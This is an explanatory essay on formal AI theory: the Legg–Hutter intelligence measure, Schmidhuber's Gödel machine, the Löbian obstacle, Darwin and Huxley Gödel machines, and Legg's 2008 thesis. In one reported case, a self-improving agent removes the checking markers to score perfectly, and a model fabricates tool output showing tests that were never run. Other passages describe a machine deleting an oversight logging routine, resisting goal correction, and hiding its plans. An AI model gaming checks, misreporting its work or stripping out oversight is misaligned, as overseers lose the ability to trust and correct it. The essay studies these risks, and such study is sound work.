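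Philosophers had argued that behaviour alone cannot establish intelligence. Ned Block imagined a machine that holds a convincing conversation by looking up every reply in an enormous table. John Searle imagined a man who answers questions in Chinese by following rules, without understanding a word. Legg and Hutter replied that they did not care how an agent succeeds. If understanding improves performance in some well-defined situation, the score already reflects it, and if it makes no measurable difference, it has no bearing on their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. They took the same view of consciousness and emotion, without denying that these exist. The reply works for a measure of what machines can do, but people who use "intelligence" to mean understanding will find that it does not address their objection.

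Several AI researchers, including Ray Kurzweil and Pei Wang, had defined intelligence as doing well with limited resources. Legg and Hutter answered that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, nobody would call it more intelligent than a person just because its brain was smaller. They still considered efficiency an important aim for engineers. An agent's score on their measure also depends on how quickly it learns from experience, since slow learners lose reward.

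Another critic, Bruce Edmonds, relied on the "no free lunch" theorem, which states that all problem-solving methods do equally well when averaged over every possible problem. But the Legg–Hutter measure does not give all problems equal weight, as the theorem does.

### Tests based on the measure

In 1998, before the formula, José Hernández-Orallo and a colleague introduced a practical test called the C-test, which consists of letter sequences with known Levin complexities. An easy item, with complexity 9, is "a, d, g, j", and the next letter is m. A harder one, with complexity 12, is "a, a, z, c, y, e, x". The next letter is g, because two sequences alternate, one going backwards through the alphabet and the other moving forward two letters at a time. People have taken the test with plausible results. But test-takers cannot influence what comes next, and Legg and Hutter thought that a full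 test of intelligence had to let the agent act.

Hernández-Orallo and Dowe (2010), in *Measuring universal intelligence*, tried to turn the interactive version into a test that people, animals and machines could all take. A short test requires environments that respond to actions immediately and distinguish between examinees. Their test adjusts its difficulty to the examinee and gives complex environments more weight than Legg and Hutter did. They designed four versions, which differ in whether the test takes the examinee's speed into account and whether the examiner can stop it at any point. In the versions that allow early stopping, the examiner gets an estimate that improves the longer the test runs.

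*Analysis of first prototype universal intelligence tests* (2011), written in Spanish, describes early trials from this project that compared AI programs with people. In one comparison, by Insa-Cabrera and colleagues, people did no better than Q-learning, a simple method that records how much reward each action has led to in each situation. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness suspected that the environments were the cause, since they had only three, six or nine states and followed random patterns, which suit simple algorithms. The test may measure something narrower than intelligence, or people's intelligence may be less general than they think.

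Legg, by then at DeepMind, and Joel Veness built their own test, the Algorithmic Intelligence Quotient. It generates random programs in BF, a programming language with only eight symbols, and uses each program as an environment. Short programs turn up more often, so the test doesn't need to weight them separately. In each cycle, the program reads the agent's latest actions and produces an observation and a reward between −100 and 100. The test discards the roughly one in ten programs that need more than 1,000 steps in a cycle. One bit in every program determines whether the sign of its rewards is reversed, so an agent that acts at random averages zero.

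They tested most agents on 10,000 sampled programs. After 100,000 cycles in each environment, the agents ranked as expected, from lowest to highest score: the random agent, one that tracked only the average reward of each action, three increasingly refined forms of Q-learning, and the approximation of AIXI that Veness had built with Hutter and others. In shorter runs the AIXI approximation lost its lead because its larger model of the world took longer to learn. Giving it more time to plan consistently raised its score, but letting it use more of its recent history stopped helping after a point.

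Changing the size of the alphabet or the order of the outputs made no important difference to the results. This somewhat reassured Legg and Veness, since the only reference machine they had tried gave sensible results. But all the changes were minor modifications of BF, which they admitted was only one data point. The experiment also shows that a bias towards short programs still leaves nontrivial environments. Almost 40% of the programs had ten symbols or fewer, but many with around thirty symbols already seemed incomprehensible to Legg and Veness.

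*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) returns to the C-test and uses large language models as the reference machines. It finds that the choice of model barely changes the ranking of the examinees. Each model's test includes only items whose descriptions that model has already processed successfully, so the test favours that model and cannot examine it fairly. The agreement between rankings is still encouraging, but language models are all shaped by human language and culture, so it is little evidence that the rankings would also agree for very different reference machines.

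### Chollet's criticism

François Chollet, then a researcher at Google, made the best-known case for a different measure in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He quoted Legg and Hutter's sentence and found two ideas in it, skill at particular tasks and the ability to adapt to new ones. He argued that AI researchers had mostly measured skill, and that designers can raise a program's skill by building in knowledge or supplying unlimited training data. A program could master any video game by storing a suitable action for a dense sample of its situations, without learning anything that carried over to other games. OpenAI Five, which learned Dota 2 from 45,000 years of play, beat top professionals, but ordinary players found reliable ways to beat it within days of its public release.

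Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills, given its prior knowledge, its experience and how difficult the tasks are to generalize to. Much of his criticism does not apply to the Legg–Hutter measure, which gives Deep Blue a very low score. A designer can build in skill at one game, but not skill in all computable environments. Chollet would discount whatever an agent knew at the start, while Legg and Hutter count only the reward, so an agent with a huge table of stored answers would score as highly on their measure as one that had worked the answers out.

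Chollet also doubted that intelligence is universal. Fit people can run, swim and climb mountains, but human bodies are not suited to the surface of Venus or the depths of the ocean, and he thought that human minds are general only in the same limited sense. He therefore argued that a useful test should concentrate on human tasks and state which human knowledge it assumes. His own test, the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), consists of puzzles based on a few concepts chosen to be close to those people have from birth. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that this approach may be too narrow and measure aptitude for one kind of puzzle. Legg and Hutter had agreed that the human brain is specialized, but they wanted a scale on which a human might rank low.

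### Ability without good goals

How a machine acquired its skills matters for understanding learning, but less for judging danger. A machine that needed a lot of data to learn its skills can do as much harm with them as one that learned efficiently. The Legg–Hutter measure is suited to judging danger because it rates performance. Genewein and colleagues use it, though not literally, as a formal basis for defining AGI and superintelligence.

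The formula contains no term for whether a goal is good. An environment that rewards curing a disease and one that rewards spreading it could be almost equally complex, so they would have almost equal weights. Legg and Veness built a simple version of this into their test, in which flipping one bit reverses the sign of the rewards and makes the agent pursue what it would otherwise avoid. A high-scoring agent is good at achieving whatever is rewarded. C. L. Burt, one of the psychologists in Legg and Hutter's collection, had already described intelligence as "intellectual and not emotional or moral".

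On this definition, a superintelligent machine wouldn't necessarily have good aims. A designer would have to provide the aims separately, and the machine would pursue bad ones just as competently. This follows from how Legg and Hutter defined intelligence, so it can't show how likely a real machine is to have bad aims. Someone who believes intelligence includes good judgement about what to want could reject the definition, but would still have to explain why a machine that performed well everywhere would also have that judgement.

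The measure is less informative about an agent with goals of its own. Legg and Hutter remarked that random behaviour scores lowest only among agents that are not trying to do badly, and that nobody could observe the intelligence of an agent that did not want to use it. An agent that pursued something other than the reward could score badly in every environment and still be highly capable. A low score is therefore weak evidence that an agent is harmless, though a high score is good evidence that it is powerful.

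## Schmidhuber's Gödel machine

Hutter gave AIXI a method of planning that never changes. Even AIXItl, the time-limited version, always chooses its programs by the same exhaustive search through proofs. Schmidhuber wanted a machine that could replace any part of its software, including the part that decides on replacements. He named it after Kurt Gödel, the logician who in 1931 constructed mathematical statements that refer to their own provability. A Gödel machine changes its code only once it has proved that the change serves its goal.

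### How the machine works

The machine is a computer that runs only once, in time steps, and exchanges inputs and outputs with an environment. Its initial software consists of a problem solver and a proof searcher, which run side by side. The problem solver deals with the environment and can be any existing learning program, even AIXItl. The proof searcher looks for improvements to the software as a whole, which takes up part of the machine's single run.

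The searcher starts from axioms, statements that it may use without proof. Schmidhuber describes six kinds:

| Axioms about | What they state | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | How each instruction changes the machine's memory | The pointer to the current instruction goes up by one unless the program jumps |
| Rewards and costs | What each input is worth, and what computing and acting cost | Total reward rises by 3 whenever two particular bits, which only outside inputs can change, read 11 |
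| Environment | How the environment may respond | It follows one of a given set of probability distributions |
| Uncertainty | The ordinary rules of arithmetic, probability and statistics | These allow a proof that some input will arrive within a certain time with a probability above 0.998 |
| Initial state | What the memory held at the start, including the software itself | Bits 7 to 9 were 010 |
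| Utility | The goal | The expected total reward from now until the end of the machine's life |

The software therefore contains a full description of itself. This is not circular, because a program can include instructions for printing its own text. The designer can choose a different goal, such as the best possible result in the worst case, as long as the goal can be written as a formula.

AIXItl goes through all proofs in order of length, which takes exponentially more time as proofs get longer. Schmidhuber's searcher instead tests short programs that write proofs, because a short program can write a long proof. These programs can add only three things to a proof: an axiom, a statement that follows from earlier ones by a rule of logic, or a reading of the machine's own memory. They therefore cannot produce an invalid proof. They also write a candidate for the new code, called the switchprog,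 which can rewrite all of the machine's software.

The search succeeds when a proof ends in what he calls a target theorem, which has the form

u(run the switchprog at time t) > u(leave the software as it is at time t)

where u is the utility. The theorem has to name a time because the machine's memory goes on changing while the machine checks the proof. The switch then takes four steps:

1. A checking routine confirms that the last line of the proof is a target theorem.
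2. It makes sure that there is still enough time to act before t.
3. It changes a single bit, the switchbit, from 0 to 1.
4. It waits until t has passed and hands control to the switchprog.

The initial software has no other way to set the switchbit or start the switchprog.

A rewrite can be as small as giving the searcher a larger share of the computing time. It can also be drastic. For example, a machine that will run for a hundred years might prove that it should spend the first ten building faster hardware. Schmidhuber expected limited rewrites to be easier to justify. In his example, it is 8 p.m., the fridge is empty and the shops close at 8:30. The machine cannot work out the best route to the supermarket in time, but it can prove that leaving now is better than going hungry and settle the details on the way.

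### The optimality theorem

A program that accepts every improvement it finds can get stuck, because a small gain now may prevent a larger one later. Schmidhuber's theorem is meant to rule this out. According to the theorem, whenever the machine switches, running the switchprog has higher utility than waiting for the searcher to find a different one.

The proof is short. If the machine doesn't switch, its present software keeps running, and that software includes the searcher. The utility of not switching therefore includes the value of every better switchprog that the searcher would find later. If waiting were worth more, the target theorem would be false, and the machine could not prove it from true axioms.

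Suppose the machine has 1,000 steps left and earns 1 per step. It finds a rewrite that would earn 2 per step, or 2,000 in total, but would delete the searcher. Suppose the axioms also imply that the searcher, left alone, will find a rewrite worth 3 per step after 100 steps. Waiting is worth 100 + 900 × 3, or 2,800, so the machine cannot prove the target theorem and does not switch. If the first rewrite keeps the searcher running at the same speed, switching is worth 100 × 2 + 900 × 3, or 2,900, and the machine can switch at once.

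The machine only has to prove which option has the higher utility, without calculating the totals, and that may be easy. For example, doubling the speed of part of the searcher will almost certainly save more steps than the change takes. The same comparison covers rewrites of rewrites, because the utility of a switchprog includes the effects of all the changes it will later make. Schmidhuber considered this one of the design's main attractions, since nobody has to add a separate program to improve the improver.

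The theorem is weaker than the name "globally optimal" suggests. It applies only to rewrites that the machine has already proved useful, so it still holds for a machine that never finds a proof and never changes its initial program. It also compares a rewrite only with continuing the current proof search, which may achieve much less than the best program could. And Schmidhuber assumes only that the axioms are consistent, but consistent axioms can be false. If the axioms about the environment rule out an event that then happens, a rewrite with a valid proof can turn out badly. Schmidhuber allowed for some of this by suggesting a probabilistic version, since real hardware makes errors and no theorem about it is certain.

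### Useful changes without a proof

Gödel showed that any consistent formal system that includes arithmetic leaves some true statements unprovable. The machine therefore cannot prove that some useful rewrites are useful. Suppose it spends half its computing time searching the whole numbers for one with a certain property, and finding it would bring a reward. If no such number exists but the axioms cannot prove this, deleting the search would free that time, but the machine may never be able to prove that the deletion is worthwhile. Schmidhuber accepted that the machine must ignore such improvements. He was not concerned, because he thought people could not do much without a proof either.

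That reply is hard to accept, since engineers usually try out a change and keep it if it works, without first proving that it will help.

Even when a proof exists, finding it may take too long. The searcher divides its time among proof-writing programs according to their probability, which falls with their length. In a language with 16 instructions, a given ten-instruction program has a probability of 1 in 2^40, so the searcher spends about a trillion steps for every step it gives to that program. Schmidhuber proved that the search has the best possible order of growth, because as proofs get harder it takes at most a constant multiple of the time the fastest proof-writing program would need. If the ten-instruction program is the fastest, that constant is about a trillion.

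Schmidhuber hoped the machine would use an early rewrite to speed up its searcher, and so reduce the constant. Hutter's systems cannot do this because their searchers are fixed. The first rewrite still has to come from the slow searcher. Schmidhuber ended his paper by asking which useful theorems a designer should supply as axioms to get a practical machine started.

### Goals that persist

The Gödel machine can rewrite its utility function, but only if it proves that the new function is better according to the old one. Schmidhuber stressed this when people asked whether the machine might adopt a bogus goal that promised huge rewards. It could not, because the promised rewards would be worthless under its current utility function. The machine might still replace a goal that is slow to compute with a simpler one that leads to the same behaviour.

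This is reassuring if the original goal is right, but the same rule also preserves a mistaken goal. A machine that earns reward for the wrong thing has no reason to adopt the correct goal, because it evaluates any change by its current goal. It would therefore approve a designer's correction only if it could prove that the correction raised utility as currently defined.

The machine may also delete safeguards in its software. Suppose the designer includes a routine that records everything the machine does so that people can inspect it, but the utility function does not mention records. Because the routine takes up time, the machine may be able to prove that it should delete the routine. A safeguard is safe from deletion only if it is part of the utility function or outside the machine's reach.

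Schmidhuber's example of an unwelcome rewrite is milder. In some environments, which he called uninteresting, the best policy is to repeat one action that activates a pleasure centre as fast as possible. In such an environment, the machine may delete most of its software, including the proof searcher, and this would be optimal by the theorem's standard. He did not see such cases as a reason for fear, and he argued against fearing superintelligence on other grounds.

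### The Löbian obstacle

When people asked Schmidhuber what prevents later rewrites from being destructive, he answered that the first proof does, because it must show that the rewrite is useful in view of everything that follows from it. But to find that proof, the machine has to reason about a successor that will itself act on proofs. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (formerly the Singularity Institute) described in 2013 why this is difficult. Their colleagues Fallenstein and Soares (2014) explained the difficulty in *Problems of self-reference in self-improving space-time embedded intelligence*, using a simple agent that closely resembles a Gödel machine.

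The agent has a safe default action, such as doing nothing. A clever but untrusted component can propose another action, together with a proof that the action's expected utility is at least as high as the default's. The agent takes the proposed action if the proof is valid, and otherwise takes the default. Its designers can see that it will never do worse than the default, as long as they trust that whatever the agent's logic proves is true.

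Suppose the proposed action is to become a successor of the same design with a better default. The agent has to prove that the successor will do at least as well as this new default. It cannot check the successor's proofs because they don't exist yet, so it needs a general principle that anything the successor proves is true. If the successor uses the same logic, that logic has to guarantee its own reliability.

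No consistent logic of this strength can do so. Applied to the statement 0 = 1, the principle reads "if the logic proves that 0 = 1, then 0 = 1". Since 0 is not equal to 1, this means that the logic never proves a contradiction. Gödel showed that such a logic can prove this about itself only if it is inconsistent. The logician Martin Löb proved the more exact result that a logic can prove "if this statement is provable, it is true" only for statements that it already proves. An agent with the general principle could therefore prove anything, including that its successor's default is the worst of all possible actions. Without the principle, it can't approve even an obviously harmless rewrite, a problem known as the Löbian obstacle.

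A second example shows why the agent should not simply trust its successor anyway. The agent's goal is that someone or something presses a button, no matter when. In each step, it can press the button or leave itself unchanged and face the same choice in the next step. It reasons that in the next step it will either press the button or have a proof that the button will be pressed later, so it can wait. It reasons the same way in every step and never presses the button. Fallenstein and Soares call this the procrastination paradox. An agent that uses only the standard axioms of mathematics avoids it, because it can't trust its successor and so can't complete the argument for waiting, which leads it to press the button.

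Fallenstein and Soares discuss two partial solutions. In the simpler one, the agent begins with a strong logic that can prove the reliability of a slightly weaker one, which can do the same for a still weaker one. Each rewrite moves the agent down one level, so an agent that starts at level seven can rewrite itself only seven times.

The other solution uses an endless sequence of logics, each of which trusts the next, so an agent can rewrite itself indefinitely. The trust covers only statements that something holds at every step, where a computer can check each step. "The AI never destroys the world" can take this form, but the argument for procrastinating fails because it relies on "Somebody will press the button one day", which cannot. Fallenstein and Soares show that comparisons of discounted reward can also take this form, under certain conditions on how the rewards are computed.

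Another approach is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with pointing out that the obstacle does not apply to agents that reason with probabilities. They sketch conditions under which agents that maximize expected utility would keep their properties as they change themselves. But according to Fallenstein and Soares, a probabilistic system by Paul Christiano and others ran into the procrastination paradox in almost the same form.

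The obstacle suggests that the machine may be able to prove very few rewrites useful. It does not refute Schmidhuber's theorem, which only concerns rewrites that the machine has already proved useful. Fallenstein and Soares expect target theorems to be very hard to prove when a system's default is to keep acting on proofs, as a Gödel machine's is. The rewrite that reduces the machine to repeating one pleasurable action largely escapes the problem, because the successor no longer relies on proofs. The difficult rewrites are those that make the machine a better reasoner, and an intelligence explosion would consist of these.

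### Tests instead of proofs

In the 1990s, before Schmidhuber proposed the Gödel machine, his group experimented with self-modifying programs. Their success-story algorithm measured how fast a program was earning reward and undid changes that had not been followed by a lasting speed-up. Schmidhuber considered the Gödel machine much more powerful in theory, but once language models could write code, researchers went back to judging changes by their results.

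The best-known example is the system that Zhang, Hu and colleagues built at the University of British Columbia, the Vector Institute in Toronto and the company Sakana AI, and described in *Darwin Gödel Machine* (2025). They argued that, for most changes to an AI system, it is impossible in practice to prove a benefit. A new testing tool, for instance, might help one coding program and hinder another. Their system therefore makes a change first and then measures the result.

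It starts with a coding agent, a Python program that gives a language model a task and two tools, one for running commands and one for editing files. In each round the system picks an agent from an archive, favouring those with high scores and few descendants. The agent examines records of its attempts at coding tasks, proposes a new feature and adds it to its code. The new version then attempts ten tasks, and it joins the archive if it can still edit code. Promising versions are tested on more tasks. Agents with low scores stay in the archive and may still be picked later.

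After 80 rounds, the best agent's score had risen from 20.0% to 50.0% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of tasks from real Python projects, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, which covers several programming languages. The agents had added ways to view and edit parts of a file, and to make several attempts at a task and choose the best. Two variants of the system did worse. In one, the original agent made all the changes, and progress soon slowed. In the other, the system kept only the latest version, so one bad change held back everything that followed.

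The improvements carried over to another language model. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which the system had not used during the search, the original agent solved 19.0% of tasks and the improved one 59.5%. The gains transferred less well across benchmarks. The agent developed on Polyglot scored 24.5% on SWE-bench, against 20.0% for the original. Selection also inflated some scores. The best agent reached 38.0% on the 50 Polyglot tasks that guided the search, but its gain was nearly a third smaller on the full benchmark.

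Like a Gödel machine, the system uses its improved programs to make further improvements. But it tests each change on only a sample of tasks, whereas a proof would cover all the consequences. Zhang and colleagues assume that an agent that is better at coding is also better at improving itself. They also kept fixed the procedure that runs the archive and chooses parents, and the language model itself, which would have been expensive to retrain. A Gödel machine could rewrite both. Genewein and colleagues think that recursive improvement of the models is plausibly already happening in another way, as AI systems create or select training data for the next generation.

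### An agent that cheated

Zhang and colleagues also tried to use the system to fix a fault in the language model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When its input became very long, the model sometimes made up a tool command and its result instead of running the tool. In one case, its output showed six tests passing when it had run none.

The researchers had the agents' code print special markers whenever the model really used a tool. If the markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating a tool. Agents scored up to 2 for avoiding this, averaged over three tasks. In 150 rounds, one agent honestly scored 1.67, partly by deleting imaginary tool use from the text. Another scored a perfect 2.0 after only two modifications. It had removed the code that printed the markers, despite instructions not to change them, so the check had nothing to detect even though the model still imitated tools.

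In the main experiments, Zhang and colleagues found no evidence of harmful behaviour, and they ran all agents in isolated environments with time limits. The cheating agent did no damage either. But a proof requirement would not have stopped it, because a proof shows only that a rewrite serves the stated goal, and here the stated goal was wrong. If a Gödel machine's utility were the score on this check, the machine could prove that removing the markers would raise its utility, and the change would be optimal under the theorem.

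### The Huxley-Gödel machine and later systems

Schmidhuber returned to the subject in 2025 with a group at KAUST. In *Huxley-Gödel Machine*, Wang, Piękos and colleagues (2026) questioned the assumption that the agents with the best scores produce the best descendants, and found that scores predicted later improvement only weakly. Their system instead judges an agent by its whole clade, the biologist Julian Huxley's term for an ancestor and all its descendants.

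Suppose agent A passes 12 of 20 tests and its descendants pass 10 of 40, while agent B passes 8 of 20 and its descendants pass 30 of 50. A scores higher than B, 60% to 40%, but A's clade has passed 22 of 60 tests (37%) and B's has passed 38 of 70 (54%), so the system is more likely to build on B. It also decides after each step whether to create a new agent or test an existing one further, so it doesn't waste tests on an agent that keeps failing.

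The best agent it found solved 56.67% of tasks on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 50% and 53.33% for two competing methods. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* (2026) tested agents on 60 tasks, so these figures correspond to 34, 30 and 32 solved tasks. The search also took 2.38 times less computing time than the Darwin Gödel machine, which is more impressive than a lead of two to four tasks.

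Wang and colleagues also connect their system to the original theory by proving that anyone who knew the true long-term value of every clade could reproduce the Gödel machine's decisions. The proof assumes that only the final agent's performance matters, that tests can be repeated under identical conditions, and that proofs use no resources. In 2003 Schmidhuber had criticized one of Hutter's algorithms for ignoring the resources used in searching for proofs, and had stressed that a machine with only one life cannot test its options repeatedly. The new theorem therefore applies to a much easier problem. Software development comes fairly close to this easier problem because a programmer can reset a test and run it again, which an agent acting in the outside world often cannot do.

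Several systems from 2026 go further. According to *Self Improvement via Fast Tree-search* (2026), Group-Evolving Agents combine changes from different branches of the family tree. The Red Queen Gödel Machine develops a reviewing agent along with the coding agent. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), Hyperagents can also edit the procedure that makes the changes. This recovers some of the original machine's ability to rewrite everything.

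Scores have risen as well. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* lists a 2026 result of 78.3% on the 60 SWE-bench tasks and 93.3% on Polyglot, apparently from the *Mendel Gödel Machine* (2026). But that system used a newer language model, so it is unclear how much of the progress came from better self-improvement.

Another recent system, AIDE², keeps a rewrite only after an evaluation that is hidden from the agent. Zhang and colleagues had found that agents cheated less often when they could not see the checking code. Hiding the code was not a complete defence, because the agent that removed the markers had never seen it.

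## Legg's 2008 thesis and his early estimates of the danger

A Gödel machine makes only the improvements it can prove useful. Legg found a related limit in his doctoral thesis. Beyond a certain complexity, people cannot prove that a powerful prediction program is powerful. Legg ended the thesis with a previously unpublished argument that people should start preparing for superintelligent machines.

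Much of the rest of the thesis explains AIXI and the measure of intelligence that Legg developed with Hutter. Hutter's convergence theorem covers only some classes of environments, and he had left open exactly which ones. Legg arranged the standard kinds of problem in AI research into a hierarchy and identified those the theorem covers. They include environments with a finite number of states in which the agent can always get from any state to any other, so that no mistake is permanent.

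Another chapter began as an attempt to scale AIXI down to something practical and ended with an improvement to temporal difference learning, a standard method. A program that uses this method estimates how much future reward to expect from each situation. After every step it moves the old estimate part of the way towards the reward it has just received plus its estimate for the new situation. A learning rate, which researchers normally tune by hand, determines how far it moves. Hutter had derived a formula for the rate in unpublished notes. Legg checked it and tested it on a chain of 21 states with a reward at one end and a penalty at the other. The program with the formula learned faster than the hand-tuned one and ended with more accurate estimates. But Legg acknowledged that the equations no longer looked much like AIXI.

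### Why powerful predictors must be complex

Legg asked how much of Solomonoff induction's power a real program could have. In his set-up, a predictor is a program with unlimited time, memory and data that reads the bits of a sequence so far and guesses the next one. It has learned a sequence if it eventually stops making mistakes.

Some very complex sequences are easy to learn. A random string of a million bits, repeated forever, has a Kolmogorov complexity of about a million bits, but a short program that looks for repetition will learn it.

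But every predictor has an opposite sequence, in which each bit is the opposite of the predictor's guess. Such sequences show why no computer can run Solomonoff induction. If a predictor guesses 0 first and then repeats the last bit it saw, its opposite sequence is 1, 0, 1, 0 and so on. The program that looks for repetition soon learns this sequence, but that program has its own opposite sequence.

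Legg's contribution was to measure how complex these opposite sequences are. A program that produces one needs only a copy of the predictor and a few instructions for flipping its guesses. If the predictor takes 1,000 bits and the flipping takes 50, the opposite sequence has a complexity of at most 1,050 bits, and the predictor never learns it. So any program that can learn every sequence with a complexity of up to 1,050 bits must be longer than 1,000 bits. In general, a predictor that can learn all sequences up to a given complexity must be about that complex itself. Random guessing doesn't help, since a program can work out which bit the predictor is less likely to choose and produce that one.

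Predictors of roughly the minimum size do exist. To cover every sequence that a program of up to 1,000 bits can generate, the designer supplies the number of such programs that go on producing output forever. The predictor runs all the programs side by side and waits until that many have produced enough bits. It then copies the next bit from one that agrees with the sequence so far. The number takes about 1,021 bits to write down, and the rest of the code has a fixed length. However, the designer would have to solve the halting problem to find the number.

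### Powerful predictors that nobody can prove powerful

Legg then proved that mathematicians cannot get round this by looking for a powerful predictor that is proven to work. Suppose a formal system contains a proof that a particular program learns every sequence of up to 1,000 bits. Someone could then write a program that searches the system's proofs one by one until it finds such a proof, then prints the predictor and stops.

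This search program is short because it needs only the rules of the formal system, a routine for checking proofs, and the number 1,000. If these take 900 bits, the search program is a 900-bit description of the predictor. But by the flipping argument, any such predictor has a complexity of more than 950 bits. This is a contradiction, so the proof cannot exist. Raising the target makes the contradiction worse, because writing a million instead of a thousand takes only about a dozen more bits, while the predictor has to be almost a million bits long.

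The exact threshold depends on the formal system and the programming language. Legg estimated it to be on the order of 1,000 bits, or about 125 typed characters. He concluded that work on very general prediction programs must eventually become mainly experimental. The same applies to agents, because choosing actions for their rewards requires predicting those rewards.

The theorem depends on requiring a predictor to learn every sequence up to the complexity limit, including those that take too long to compute in practice. Legg also proved that one fixed, short program can learn every sequence whose nth bit takes fewer than 2^n steps to compute. For the 100th bit, that allows up to 2^100 steps, which would take about 40 million years at 10^15 steps per second, the speed of the fastest supercomputer in 2008. The sequences that require complex predictors are therefore ones that nobody could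 compute in practice. The short program is also impractical, because it tries all programs up to n bits long. A more useful theory would limit the time available to both the sequence and the predictor, but Legg expected this to be much harder to analyse. His theorems rule out a simple, practical version of Solomonoff induction, but they do not show that the programs people need must be complex or impossible to analyse.

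In a 2016 Nintil blog post, *On the possible futility of Friendly AI research*, Artir nevertheless suggested that if nobody could prove that an algorithm was powerful, perhaps nobody could prove that a superintelligence was friendly. Legg had once thought he had a sketch of such a proof, but it did not hold up. A commenter replied that a proof of safety could assume the machine was powerful and show that it would then be safe, and added that people trust laptops not to burst into flames without any proof. Artir later became more optimistic.

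The commenter's first reply seems right, since Legg's theorem is about proofs of power. Defining "friendly" may be the harder problem. Goertzel and Pitt (2012), in *Nine Ways to Bias Open-Source AGI Toward Friendliness*, thought it unlikely that any method could guarantee friendliness. One difficulty they raised is that a proof would need a formal definition of the goal, which they called subtler than it might seem, citing two pieces Legg wrote in 2006.

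### The argument of the last chapter

In the final chapter Legg set out to show only that nobody can rule out superintelligent machines. His argument has four steps:

1. The human brain is a physical machine and is far from the most intelligent one possible.
2. There are several ways in which people might build a more intelligent one, and it is not obvious that they will all fail.
3. The effect on humanity would be immense, for good or ill.
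4. Society works out its moral principles slowly, so people should start before such machines seem close.

For the first step, Legg compared the brain with the technology of 2008:

| | Brain | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Power | 25 watts | 10 million watts for a large supercomputer |
| Width of a connection | About 1 micrometre | 45 nanometres |
| Signal speed | Up to 75 metres per second | 300 million metres per second |
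| Signal frequency | A few hundred per second | 4 billion per second |

Legg assumes that signals in wires travel at the speed of light in empty space. Signals on a chip are slower, but even at a hundredth of that speed they would travel 40,000 times as fast as those in a nerve fibre. Evolution also had to fit the brain into a mobile body, whereas a machine can fill a building. One machine can copy its knowledge directly to another, which would make education obsolete.

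Faster parts alone do not make a better mind. Legg crudely estimated that the brain performs about 10^16 operations per second, ten times as many as the fastest supercomputer of the time, on about as much power as a dim light bulb. But to show that the brain is not the limit of intelligence, he needed only to argue that a similar design could be made larger or faster. He rejected the objection that brains contain some special ingredient as vitalism, the old belief that living things depend on a non-physical force. He conceded, however, that designing a superintelligent machine might be beyond human ability.

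Legg discussed three ways of building a superintelligent machine. One was to find a theory that would make something like AIXI efficient, which no one had come close to doing. A scaled-down version by Hutter and a colleague could play only simple repeated games and looked no more than eight cycles ahead. Legg considered such a theoretical breakthrough impossible to predict.

Researchers might also simulate a brain. Legg argued that they could do this without understanding how the whole brain works, as long as they copied its basic units and connections faithfully. The most important part would be the neocortex, the outer layer responsible for vision, language and planning, which has nearly the same structure throughout. When researchers rerouted a newborn ferret's nerves so that the visual area received sound, that area learned to process sound. IBM had recently simulated a network the size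 of a mouse's neocortex, with 8 million neurons and 50 billion connections, at one-seventh of real speed. The human cortex has about 10^14 connections, so simulating it at full speed the same way would need about 14,000 times as much computing power.

The third possibility was artificial evolution. Natural evolution took about three billion years to get from simple cells to multicellular life, but engineers could skip that stage by giving their programs simulated bodies. They could also select directly for intelligence, which natural selection does not do. Legg proposed basing the selection on his measure. He thought computing power might be the biggest obstacle, and suggested asking volunteers around the world to donate computer time.

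The field's largest advances later came from training large neural networks on human writing, which does not quite match any of these approaches. Legg mentioned neural networks only as one of a dozen techniques that might suddenly improve. This does little to weaken his argument, since he allowed for other approaches and claimed only that at least one might succeed.

Legg wrote that people dominate life on earth through their intelligence, so a machine that far surpassed it would have enormous power. It could bring unprecedented wealth or "some kind of a nightmare scenario". He noted that people had debated racial and gender equality for centuries and still had not settled those debates everywhere. If they waited until intelligent machines seemed very likely to appear soon, he warned, it would be too late to think through the issues the machines raised.

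### The Singularity Institute and the warning about power

Legg called the Singularity Institute perhaps the premier organisation dedicated to the safe development of powerful AI. He saw the speakers at its 2007 conference, including the MIT roboticist Rodney Brooks and the investor Peter Thiel, as evidence that people were starting to take the subject seriously. He also listed others who had warned of the dangers, including the philosopher Nick Bostrom and Martin Rees, then president of the Royal Society. According to Legg, the institute followed the work on AIXI with interest, and Nick Hay, a doctoral student associated with the institute, was examining whether the theory could help with safety.

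Legg qualified his praise by remarking that none of the writings of Eliezer Yudkowsky, the institute's principal researcher, had yet appeared in mainstream peer-reviewed journals. In 2009 he criticised the institute's strategy on his blog. He had the impression that it trusted only a single, centrally coordinated project to build a provably correct system, and he thought betting on one such project meant almost certain failure.

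The thesis ends with Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt and absolute power corrupts absolutely. Legg found this perhaps too pessimistic about human nature. He saw power as neither good nor evil, and wrote that "power amplifies intention". He thought a superintelligent machine would come close to absolute power, and that careful preparation might avert disaster and bring an age of great prosperity.

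### What carries the argument and what it leaves out

The argument rests mostly on the size of the stakes and the time needed to prepare. It does not depend on Good's intelligence explosion or on a specific date.

The weakest step in the argument is from possibility to probability. Legg showed that it is not obvious that every approach will fail, then assumed at least a small probability of success in the foreseeable future. But people can be unable to rule something out and still have little reason to expect it. If the probability were one in a billion, the case for spending much effort on preparation would be weak, and Legg did not say how low the probability would have to be for preparation to stop being prudent. His own view went well beyond this argument, since by 2008 he had been predicting for years that human-level AI would arrive in about 2025.

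Legg also did not explain how a machine would cause harm. If power amplifies intention, the obvious danger is a machine that has bad intentions or serves someone who does. Elsewhere in the thesis he wrote that people should define a machine's main objective, but he did not discuss what happens if they define it badly.

Other writers explained how a machine could do harm without malice. Goertzel and Pitt summarise a 2008 argument by Steve Omohundro that almost any advanced AI would try to protect itself, acquire resources and preserve its goals, because doing so helps achieve most goals. A 2016 discussion on the economics site Econlib gives the standard example. A machine built to make as many paperclips as possible doesn't hate people, but it could make more paperclips by killing them and using their atoms. It would also have reason to hide its plans until it was nearly certain to succeed.

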